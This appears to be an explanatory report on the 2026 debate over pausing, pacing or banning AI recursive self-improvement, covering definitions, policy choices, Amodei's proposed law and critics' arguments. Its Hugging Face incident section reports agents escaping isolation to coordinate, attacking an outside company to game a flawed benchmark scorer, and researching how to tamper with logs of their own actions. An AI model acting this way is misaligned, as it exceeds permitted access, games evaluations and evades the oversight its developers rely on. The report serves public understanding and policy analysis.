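# Whether to Let an Intelligence Explosion Continue: The Public and Policy Debate over Who Decides and on What Basis

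## What is being decided, and how it became a political question

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. For about sixty years, mainly mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers discussed the idea. It reached legislatures in 2026 because frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic) had begun to hand a substantial part of their research to their own models. The dispute is over whether to let that process continue, slow it, halt it or forbid it, and who may decide.

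### Good's argument and the present terms

In the mid-1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument by imagining an "ultraintelligent machine", able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) quotes his reasoning. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Quotations often omit his proviso that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

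Good argued that machine intelligence would increase, but he didn't say how fast. The current definition is mostly about speed, and its "years into months" wording comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. All wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). Nobody has settled how much acceleration is enough to count, and Davidson and colleagues call any exact line fairly arbitrary. A law against "an intelligence explosion" as such would therefore give regulators little to measure, and actual proposals apply to something more concrete, such as a training run, a use of a model or a level of ability.

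The acceleration comes from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which people use AI systems to build better ones, which then help build the next. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops by how long each takes to complete a cycle.

- In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods of its successors. The main delay is the training of a new model, about three months.
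- In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which manufacturers then need many months to produce in quantity.
- In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which takes years.

The software loop gets most of the political attention. It is the fastest, it needs no new factory, and it can run inside a single company.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers could in principle reach it slowly, without an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues also raise the possibility that an explosion could produce systems that outdo every expert in mathematics or hacking well before they do so in general, which would give society more time to respond. A law against superintelligence would therefore forbid different things from a law against RSI. Definitions also vary. The progressive news site Common Dreams,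 for instance, describes superintelligence as a self-improving AI, which would exclude a system that far surpassed people but played no part in its own development.

### What already happens and what does not

AI-assisted research is ordinary practice. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes a July 2025 meeting on the subject, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, held for company researchers, officials and academics. It reports that staff at frontier developers used AI tools for much of their coding, and used models to filter training data and grade other models' answers. One company employee described generating around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. Some observers saw this as the start of Good's loop, while others thought it was closer to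 the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

The practice has since gone much further. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision.

Full RSI means that an AI system builds its successor with no human involvement. No developer has demonstrated this. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the productivity gains from automated research were still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching the level needed. There are no agreed milestones on the continuum between today's practice and full RSI.

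People use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) loosely, which makes the debate harder to follow. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that RSI "is starting to happen" across the industry, he means that AI is doing a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI. A reader who takes the term to mean full RSI will think the claim is false, and some of the disagreement over whether RSI has begun comes from this difference in usage.

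### Training, internal deployment and release

A rule can apply to a model at three stages. Training is the computation that produces the model; large runs can take three months or more, and shorter rounds of further training follow. Internal deployment is the company's use of the model in its own work, before or without public release. Public release is when customers get access.

Release is the easiest of the three for a government to see, and product law usually applies there, but the feedback loop can continue without it. Toner and colleagues found that developers often use new models for AI research before releasing them. A company that never released another model could still use each one to build the next, and outsiders might notice nothing until the results were large. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed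 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies to increasingly keep systems with advanced research skills for internal use. A strict release rule could widen the gap between what a company has and what the public knows about, because it would delay the public's access but not the company's.

A rule that counts only the computation in large training runs would miss part of the loop, because developers can also improve an existing model through further training and better tools without starting a large new run. The loop closes when companies use their own models internally for AI research. Chan and colleagues judge that the existing reporting regimes, including California's and New York's frontier AI acts and the European Union's code of practice, either cover this use inadequately or fail to specify what companies should report about it.

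### Five choices

The debate over whether to let an intelligence explosion continue involves at least five possible policies, not just a yes-or-no choice. The clearest way to tell them apart is to ask what a frontier developer would have to do differently as soon as each took effect.

| Choice | Monday morning at a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| No new limits | Nothing changes. The company trains, uses and releases models under existing law and its own policies. |
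| Reporting only | Research goes on as before. Staff start to record set indicators and send them to a government office or an outside auditor. |
| Pacing | Training goes on. A team that wants to take the next step, such as giving a new model wider internal use, must first meet a safety condition or stay within a speed limit, and waits if it cannot. |
| Pause until conditions are met | Engineers stop the work that the rule covers and may not restart it until someone certifies the conditions. Existing models can go on serving customers unless the rule covers them too. |
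| Ban | Managers close the forbidden line of work and reassign its people and chips. Only a change in the law would reopen it. |

Reporting matters because companies hold nearly all the relevant data. Chan and colleagues want developers to disclose what fraction of research contributions comes from AI, how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how spending divides among human staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI workers. They also want to know how a company decides to widen a model's internal use. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access close to an employee's, would make such reports more credible, though the arrangement is still a form of reporting if the evaluator cannot stop anything. In Amodei's plan, these evaluators verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether models pursue what their developers intend.

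A policy counts as pacing if it makes somebody wait. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training"; companies would take the time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, lists a stricter version, a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. Another version is a waiting period, during which a company may not use a newly trained model to improve later ones. Of these, the speed limit most clearly requires a way to measure how fast capabilities are growing. In November 2026, OpenAI offered perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It published the figure for its own models and urged other companies to do the same, according to Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, *AI #196*. Perplexity may not track the abilities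 that worry people, however.

Calls for a pause differ in what would end it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place, according to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until federal safety regulations exist, as Common Dreams describes it. Congress and an agency could meet the bill's condition by writing rules. Christiano's condition depends on research results that may come late or never, so the pause he wants could last as long as a ban.

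The same bill would also prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligent systems. This ban might change less at first than a pause on frontier training, although it sounds more drastic. A pause would immediately stop identifiable machines, but no company yet has a superintelligence to switch off. Company lawyers would first have to work out whether any current project counts as developing one under the statute's definition.

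Governments can also prepare for a pause without ordering one. GovAI's list includes monitoring high-stakes AI research experiments and building the ability to shut them down if needed.

### The Hugging Face incident

Most parties to the debate cite an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents (AI models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) on a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to be isolated from the rest, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents broke in and obtained private information. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*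 (METR, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

METR found that many of the agents had been given tasks that an unintended flaw in the benchmark made impossible, and that they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. The attack grew out of that search. It seemed to METR to be aimed mainly at understanding how the automated scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. Agents joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. Some ran experiments that risked their own score to gather information for the group, and agents also researched ways to tamper with the records of their own actions.

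The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. They received no payment but accepted free computing credits for their experiments. Their data omits a small fraction of the activity, and there was so much to read that they had to delegate much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The broad course of events seems well established, but the motive is an inference, and METR presents it that way.

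None of the agents was building a successor, so the incident is not evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun. It is relevant to control, because automated AI research would put very large numbers of capable agents to work inside a company, and here a company failed to contain such a group. At least one of the models involved was internal to OpenAI, so a rule on releasing models would not have covered it. Amodei gives the incident as one of his two reasons for pacing. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears, by his own extrapolation, that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

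### Dates, 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: an open letter calls for a pause in the training of the most powerful AI models.
- July 2025: the Georgetown workshop on automated AI research meets behind closed doors.
- September 2025: California enacts its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
- October 2025: a public statement calls for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence.
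- December 2025: New York enacts its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.
- June 2026: Anthropic publishes an account of its progress toward recursive self-improvement.
- 11 July 2026: OpenAI's agents begin their attack on Hugging Face.
- 26 August 2026: METR publishes its investigation.
- September 2026: Amodei calls on the industry to pace the frontier.
- September 2026: Sanders and Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.
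- 28 September 2026: Chan and colleagues publish their warning, by which time, as Stan notes, OpenAI has paused training of its most capable models.
- November 2026: METR, reporting from inside Anthropic, guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration there, a finding that *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) sets against several sceptics.
- November 2026: Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, writes that superintelligence is arriving, and Sanders urges "the new Democratic majority" to pause advanced AI development.
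- 21 November 2026: Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports a call by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks for a pause on frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak's reply that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".
- By 26 November 2026: OpenAI releases a new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra.
- By 3 December 2026: Amodei publishes a second essay, with five elements that he wants in AI legislation, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*.

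## The case for letting AI development continue

A person can think AI is dangerous and still oppose new limits on it. The strongest argument for continuing is that a limit is justified only if it does less harm than the danger it guards against. That danger is uncertain, while a limit could delay medical and economic gains, give a rival country the lead, discourage investment, and let officials decide which companies may do research. People who favour continuing disagree widely about how much each of these harms matters. Several would accept some limits, and some of their premises contradict one another.

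The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen goes furthest, writing in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", as Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* recounts. Anyone who takes this literally must reject pacing, pauses and bans, including a short wait for a safety test, and could accept only reporting rules that slowed nobody down.

### National strength

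President Donald Trump's main argument is competition with China. In mid-September 2026 he told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead and should stay there "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reports that in posts on 14 September he called warnings that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX", wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and predicted that AI and data centres could drive more growth than oil or the internet. Later that month he wrote that his government would not obstruct or slow the industry in any way, and announced an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, according to the Czech site iDNES.cz's *Trump se opřel do kritiků umělé inteligence*.

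Trump had made a similar argument a year earlier, when he launched his AI action plan in July 2025. He compared the industry to a newborn baby that "foolish rules" must not stop, and asked for a single federal standard to override state laws, as KIOS's *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025) reports.

These reasons have different consequences for policy. If the warnings are a hoax, no rule against loss of control is worth having. The argument about the race with China applies to rules that slow American companies more than Chinese ones, but not to a limit that both countries kept. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that a slowdown would threaten the American lead less than many people think. The appeal to existing powers is an objection only to new legislation. Trump wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from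 doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, according to the Associated Press's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He is therefore claiming the right to decide case by case what AI companies may do, rather than leaving them alone.

Leading Republicans in Congress are more open to rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposes a moratorium and hurried legislation because he expects they would let China pull ahead, but he wants companies to lead in making AI safer. Senate Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz has called slowing AI an "impossible endeavor" but accepts that there should be "rules and guardrails". Either man could consistently support mandatory testing if it didn't cause long delays.

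### Companies that set their own pace

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, accepts that a company may need to slow down but sees no need for companies to do it together. He wrote in September that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace and can act on its own (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He thinks the incentive comes from legal liability and from customers, who will abandon agents that don't follow their instructions. As an example, he says Meta held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to do the same (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026).

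Zuckerberg also supports independent evaluators, and he urges companies to devote most of their computing to serving people rather than "racing towards recursive self-improvement". This voluntary limit on the feedback loop would be loose, because a large company could devote most of its computing to customers and still use an enormous amount for automated research.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, reached a similar conclusion, telling the labs to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", WYSO reports. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, is more sceptical of any slowdown. He considers safety an engineering matter and reasons that people can control AI systems because people build them, which lessens the need for new regulation or a slowdown, according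 to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The Hugging Face incident counts against that inference, since people had built those agents too.

The incentives Zuckerberg describes work best on products that customers can see. Customers can leave a company whose agent misbehaves, but they can't see what it deploys internally. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and no company could pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, adds that rivals use any delay to win customers, investors and researchers. Each company may agree that a slowdown would be safer and still refuse to go first. Meta's delay is evidence that a company will delay one product by some months, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if a lead in automated research were at stake.

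Some people who oppose a pause by one company support a global one. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) favors a global pause, ideally lasting decades, but rejects the view that safety-minded companies must stop even if their rivals continue. He argues that by stopping alone they would lose a lead that they could otherwise use for alignment research just before superintelligence arrived. Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) replies that Alexander has attacked a weak version of the idea. A company could halt its capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody followed. Irving concedes that companies would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and that they rarely act on such evidence. Alexander's case for continuing applies only to a company whose rivals would not stop, so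 it gives no reason to oppose a halt that binds everyone.

### Smith's objection to the debate itself

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks the argument over intelligence explosions is mostly a distraction. In a 20 November 2026 essay on his blog, Noahpinion, he argues that if an explosion is possible, it will happen. In his view, even people who doubt that AI is speeding up its own development accept that its capabilities are rising steadily. If an explosion begins at some level of ability, steady progress will reach that level. Halving the pace might delay it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030.

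Only a complete halt would prevent an intelligence explosion, and Smith doesn't believe anyone could achieve one. He quotes the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that banning it only ensures someone else gets it first. Smith also doesn't expect alignment research to keep up once progress becomes explosive, because AI systems would by then be doing that research and determining their own alignment.

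He also doubts that an explosion would look very different from what is already happening. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving mathematical problems no person had solved, and nobody counts that as an explosion. Technologies such as electric power spread quickly once they became useful enough to adopt. Steady progress in AI could therefore bring sudden economic upheavals without an explosion.

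Smith's dates follow from the fact that halving the pace doubles the time remaining. Pacing therefore adds the least time when the threshold is closest, which is when its supporters most want it. But Smith treats pacing as a general slowdown, and some proposals would act directly on the feedback loop. In his second essay, Amodei calls for a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models, according to a summary by the conservative site Hot Air. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Such a rule could stretch an explosion over years if each generation brought a modest gain, but Smith's pessimism would be justified if each gain were very large.

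Smith considers AI dangerous. In August, introducing Fist and Khan's guest post *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, he saw a "substantial chance" that AI would kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses. He suggested that a slowdown could buy time to improve security around biology laboratories. His November essay accepts that frightened governments could engineer a slowdown, and that pacing might help alignment research if progress stayed steady. His argument gives a reason to expect little from pacing once an explosion is possible, but it doesn't rebut the other reasons for slowing down.

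### The fear of never restarting

The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), on the forum LessWrong, has almost the opposite worry, that AI would be easy to stop but very hard to restart. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-run trend towards denser and cheaper chips, and to the recent growth of investment. That growth depends on momentum, the cost of debt and market sentiment, and wolajacy argues that progress looks exponential only because spending has grown so fast. A pause would break the momentum, so wolajacy thinks it "probably equals an AI winter", a long collapse in funding and interest that would leave only Moore's law to drive progress. Because wolajacy regards never building superintelligence as worse than a moderate risk of extinction, the post concludes that development should go ahead now, while funding is available.

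The evidence that markets are fragile is mixed. The essay cites a recent crisis over Jensen Huang's position at Nvidia. Mowshowitz recounts that the market fell so far that Trump intervened to reinstate him. The fall supports the claim that investors panic easily, but the intervention suggests that a government might work hard to revive AI investment after a pause. Technology shares slipped after Amodei's first essay in September. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after his second, which announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the news caused. None of these episodes resembles a halt of a year or more.

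An AI winter is very different from never building superintelligence. Cheaper chips would gradually lower the cost of starting again, and researchers would still know how to train the existing models. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI safety researcher Katja Grace (2026) thinks the risk of a very long stop is low because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again.

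Grace addresses whether people would want to restart, but wolajacy's concern is whether anyone would pay for it. For the loss to be permanent, future investors would also have to keep refusing to fund a technology with enormous expected returns. That is possible if a pause changes laws and public attitudes for good, but it conflicts with Vinge's claim that competitive advantage makes AI unstoppable. Anyone who combines Smith's argument with wolajacy's has to explain how a halt could be both impossible to achieve and permanent.

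The momentum argument is strongest against long or open-ended pauses. A short delay with a known end date, or a requirement to give evaluators access, gives investors much less reason to leave.

### Who would control the regulator

After Amodei's second essay, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He complained that Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Max Hodak's objection that a training ban would require a surveillance state rests on a similar distrust of government.

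1. To stop a dangerous line of AI research, a regulator needs the power to block training or internal use at any company.
2. Officials with that power can use it selectively, and a company will find it hard to prove that a safety finding was only a pretext.
3. Advanced AI brings so much wealth and military strength that officials and favoured companies have strong reasons to misuse the power.
4. Courts, elections and rival agencies may be too slow or too weak to prevent this.
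5. Creating such a regulator therefore risks entrenching one company or one government, and that could be worse than the danger the regulator is meant to prevent.

There is already some evidence for the second premise. In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to temporarily ban Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. In Liron Shapira's *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, the commentator Prakash Narayanan called the ban a bit of "a small tyranny" and relayed criticism that such unstructured regulation looked selective and vengeful. Shapira, who wants AI paused, agreed that the motives were bad but welcomed the ban because it showed that a government could stop a model.

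But the government did this under powers it already had, without a dedicated AI regulator. Refusing to create one would leave officials free to do it again. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal might restrain them more than the present arrangement does. Le Pogam's complaint that Amodei ignores the officials is also somewhat overstated, because under the essay's proposal, according to Hot Air's summary, the government could block a model only through a defined administrative process. The fourth premise fairly challenges that safeguard, since a determined president may override the process.

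Power can also build up without a regulator. In an August essay, Zuckerberg called for the power of advanced AI to be spread widely rather than concentrated in a few companies, institutions or governments. An intelligence explosion inside one company could concentrate that power faster than any agency would. Someone worried mainly about tyranny could reasonably oppose a single federal licensing office and still support public reporting, several independent evaluators, or limits on what one company may do in secret. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, takes a similar position. She told MeriTalk that industry norms putting safety ahead of speed could be an important first step, and that they should protect individual rights.

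### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its established companies. Le Pogam accuses Anthropic of inviting it, arguing that large labs can afford many lawyers and so will write the rules and shut out newcomers. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* makes a milder charge, that a slower pace protects incumbents and their investors from challengers. It adds that self-regulation could turn into a cartel.

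Amodei replies that the regulation Anthropic has supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". He also argues that voluntary steps are not enough and that only a law can secure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). On this account, Anthropic wants rules because its rivals might otherwise ignore precautions it already takes.

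A passage that Hot Air reproduces disputes the first part of this reply. According to the passage, draft legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations. Today's leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times as many, and the California and New York laws set their thresholds at 10^26. If the passage describes the draft correctly, the rules would cover many models well behind the frontier, including some from smaller companies. That is a serious objection to the draft, but Congress could meet it by setting a higher threshold and raising it as models grow.

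Critics also disagree about how Anthropic would benefit. On X, some accuse it of trying to preserve its lead, and others accuse it of making competitors wait while it catches up. The proposed waiting period might do neither. Anthropic's own 14-day version covers only new models that advance the frontier. A law that measured the frontier across the whole industry would help challengers, because the leader would have to wait while they carried on.

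Hot Air argues that few people outside the AI companies have the expertise to serve as evaluators, and that most of those who do are part of the movement Anthropic came from. Amodei would allow evaluators to come directly from government, but an agency would still have to hire them from this small pool. Zuckerberg's call for a larger and more varied set of evaluators would reduce the risk that one movement dominates, while keeping outside evaluation.

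A company's commercial motive is a reason to check what it says about itself, but it doesn't make its safety proposal wrong. Anthropic told investors in October that it had put off a training run by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to begin the run. These are good reasons to distrust voluntary restraint, and they also support the outside checks that Amodei wants Congress to require.

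## The case for slowing AI down without stopping it

Supporters of pacing share several premises with people who want AI development to continue without new limits. Dario Amodei, the most prominent supporter, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful systems first. But he thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and protect their models, and that companies need more time to do this well than the present pace allows.

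He made the case in two essays. The first, which he published on 12 September 2026, set out three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

- Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
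- The United States and other democracies seek an understanding with China and other authoritarian governments, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) added five principles for legislation. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead, values AI's benefits and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

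### Why time is worth more now than in 2023

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can observe and try to correct. He therefore believes that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

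Amodei would use the time for better day-to-day operations at the companies, alignment, more testing, and interpretability (the science of what happens inside a model), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants the public to have time to deliberate.

The Hugging Face incident supports the first half of this argument. It taught investigators how large groups of agents can coordinate against instructions, which they could not have learned from the models of 2023. The second half, that lessons from current models will apply to much more capable ones, is less certain. OpenAI reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, so some lessons may soon be out of date. Another problem is that if better models make better research subjects, a company can always justify building one more before it slows down.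 Amodei needs a point at which the danger outweighs what researchers would learn, and his warning about a more capable swarm suggests he thinks that point is close.

### Who agreed, and to what

The idea predates Amodei's essays. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which his September essay links to.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. OpenAI then matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed the September essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei did not publish the five legislative principles until eleven weeks later, so the September support for pacing is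 weak evidence that a company would accept a legal waiting period or let a government block its training runs.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in his November post that coming models could automate AI research and that people might lose control of unconstrained self-improvement. He urged the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable and to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path, but he did not endorse a particular remedy. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, objected that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene, Common Dreams reports. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes a coordinated slowdown, so the post cannot count as a commitment by Meta.

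OpenAI made a more specific proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The main test for the first threshold would be monitorability, or whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, the text-prediction measure it now publishes for its own models. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the plan builds on a 22 November essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree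 on shared measures of progress.

OpenAI's limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because Altman and Brockman think people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Amodei's thresholds would let a company continue once its safety measures were good enough. Amodei goes further on enforcement, because he wants Congress to act. OpenAI names no government role or enforcement body, as *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) points out, and it gives no numerical threshold or timetable. OpenAI says it wants shared standards because its September pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage and it cannot tell whether other companies take comparable precautions, but a standard that rivals may ignore would not solve that problem.

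### Five principles for a law

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Companies that complied could still be held liable for harm, and states would remain largely free to pass stricter rules.

The first principle is risk assessment. A company would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. The requirement would cover internal use, which existing reporting laws cover poorly, because an unreleased model can go wrong or be stolen as easily as a released one. Mowshowitz strongly supports independent audits of these assessments but doubts that a law could prevent a determined company from writing one without substance. He cites Anthropic itself, which wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate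 policy for its own use.

Second, government agencies or testers they license would examine every frontier model for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and national security risks. Amodei had already asked for mandatory testing in June, when his list of risks included automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if it found an unacceptable risk, but it would have to follow a defined administrative process, which Amodei intends to guard against "arbitrary, secretive" decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports this power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature, but he prefers them to letting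 companies weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

The third element would make embedded evaluators compulsory at every frontier developer. Amodei bases the idea on banking, where government supervisors work on site alongside employees. The other rules depend heavily on this one, since an agency with nobody inside a company would have to rely on the company's own account of when a training run ended and what the new model did next. Mowshowitz writes that the companies' voluntary arrangements have so far not given evaluators full employee-like access.

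The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Amodei treats RSI as a spectrum from routine jobs, such as writing code to filter data, to full RSI, which he calls "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. To draw a line between them, he proposes the waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Safety work with the new model could continue during the wait. According to Freedom Bunker, he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep the loop from getting out of control and give people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

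Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve future models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow longer.

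Either version would limit when a model may work on its successors but not how much of the work it may do. Once the waiting period ended, the rule by itself would not stop a company from handing nearly all its research to the new model. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, made a similar criticism, telling TechCrunch that the proposals would still let the industry come "dangerously close to the line", according to Common Dreams.

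The fifth principle could fill that gap. Amodei wants governments to pace AI by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved correspondingly, as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A qualified agency would choose the thresholds, and his essay doesn't propose specific ones, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI. In September he also considered capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a cap only slows it down.

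Lifland and his colleagues prefer the cap. Two of them, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so case-by-case approval could give risky work official approval. A regulator can enforce a cap by counting computation. It would have to measure both capability and safety to enforce Amodei's thresholds, and then decide whether a model was safe enough for its level of capability. Perplexity might help measure capability, but OpenAI has proposed no comparable number for safety.

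### How much time the waiting period would add

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calculates how much delay Anthropic's 14-day waits would add. He supposes that once recursive self-improvement (RSI) takes off, six more generations of models lead to a superintelligence that the company can no longer stop. He also supposes that no capability research happens during the waits and that no backlog of unused advances builds up. Under these assumptions, the rule adds 84 days (6 × 14).

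On the same assumptions, the proposed law would provide between 360 days (6 × 60) and 540 days (6 × 90), compared with less than three months under Anthropic's own rule. Amodei's "extra year or two" is 365 to 730 days. To gain two years over six generations, each wait would have to last about 122 days.

The total delay depends as much on the number of generations as on the length of each wait. Häggström thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate. With three, the law would add only 180 to 270 days.

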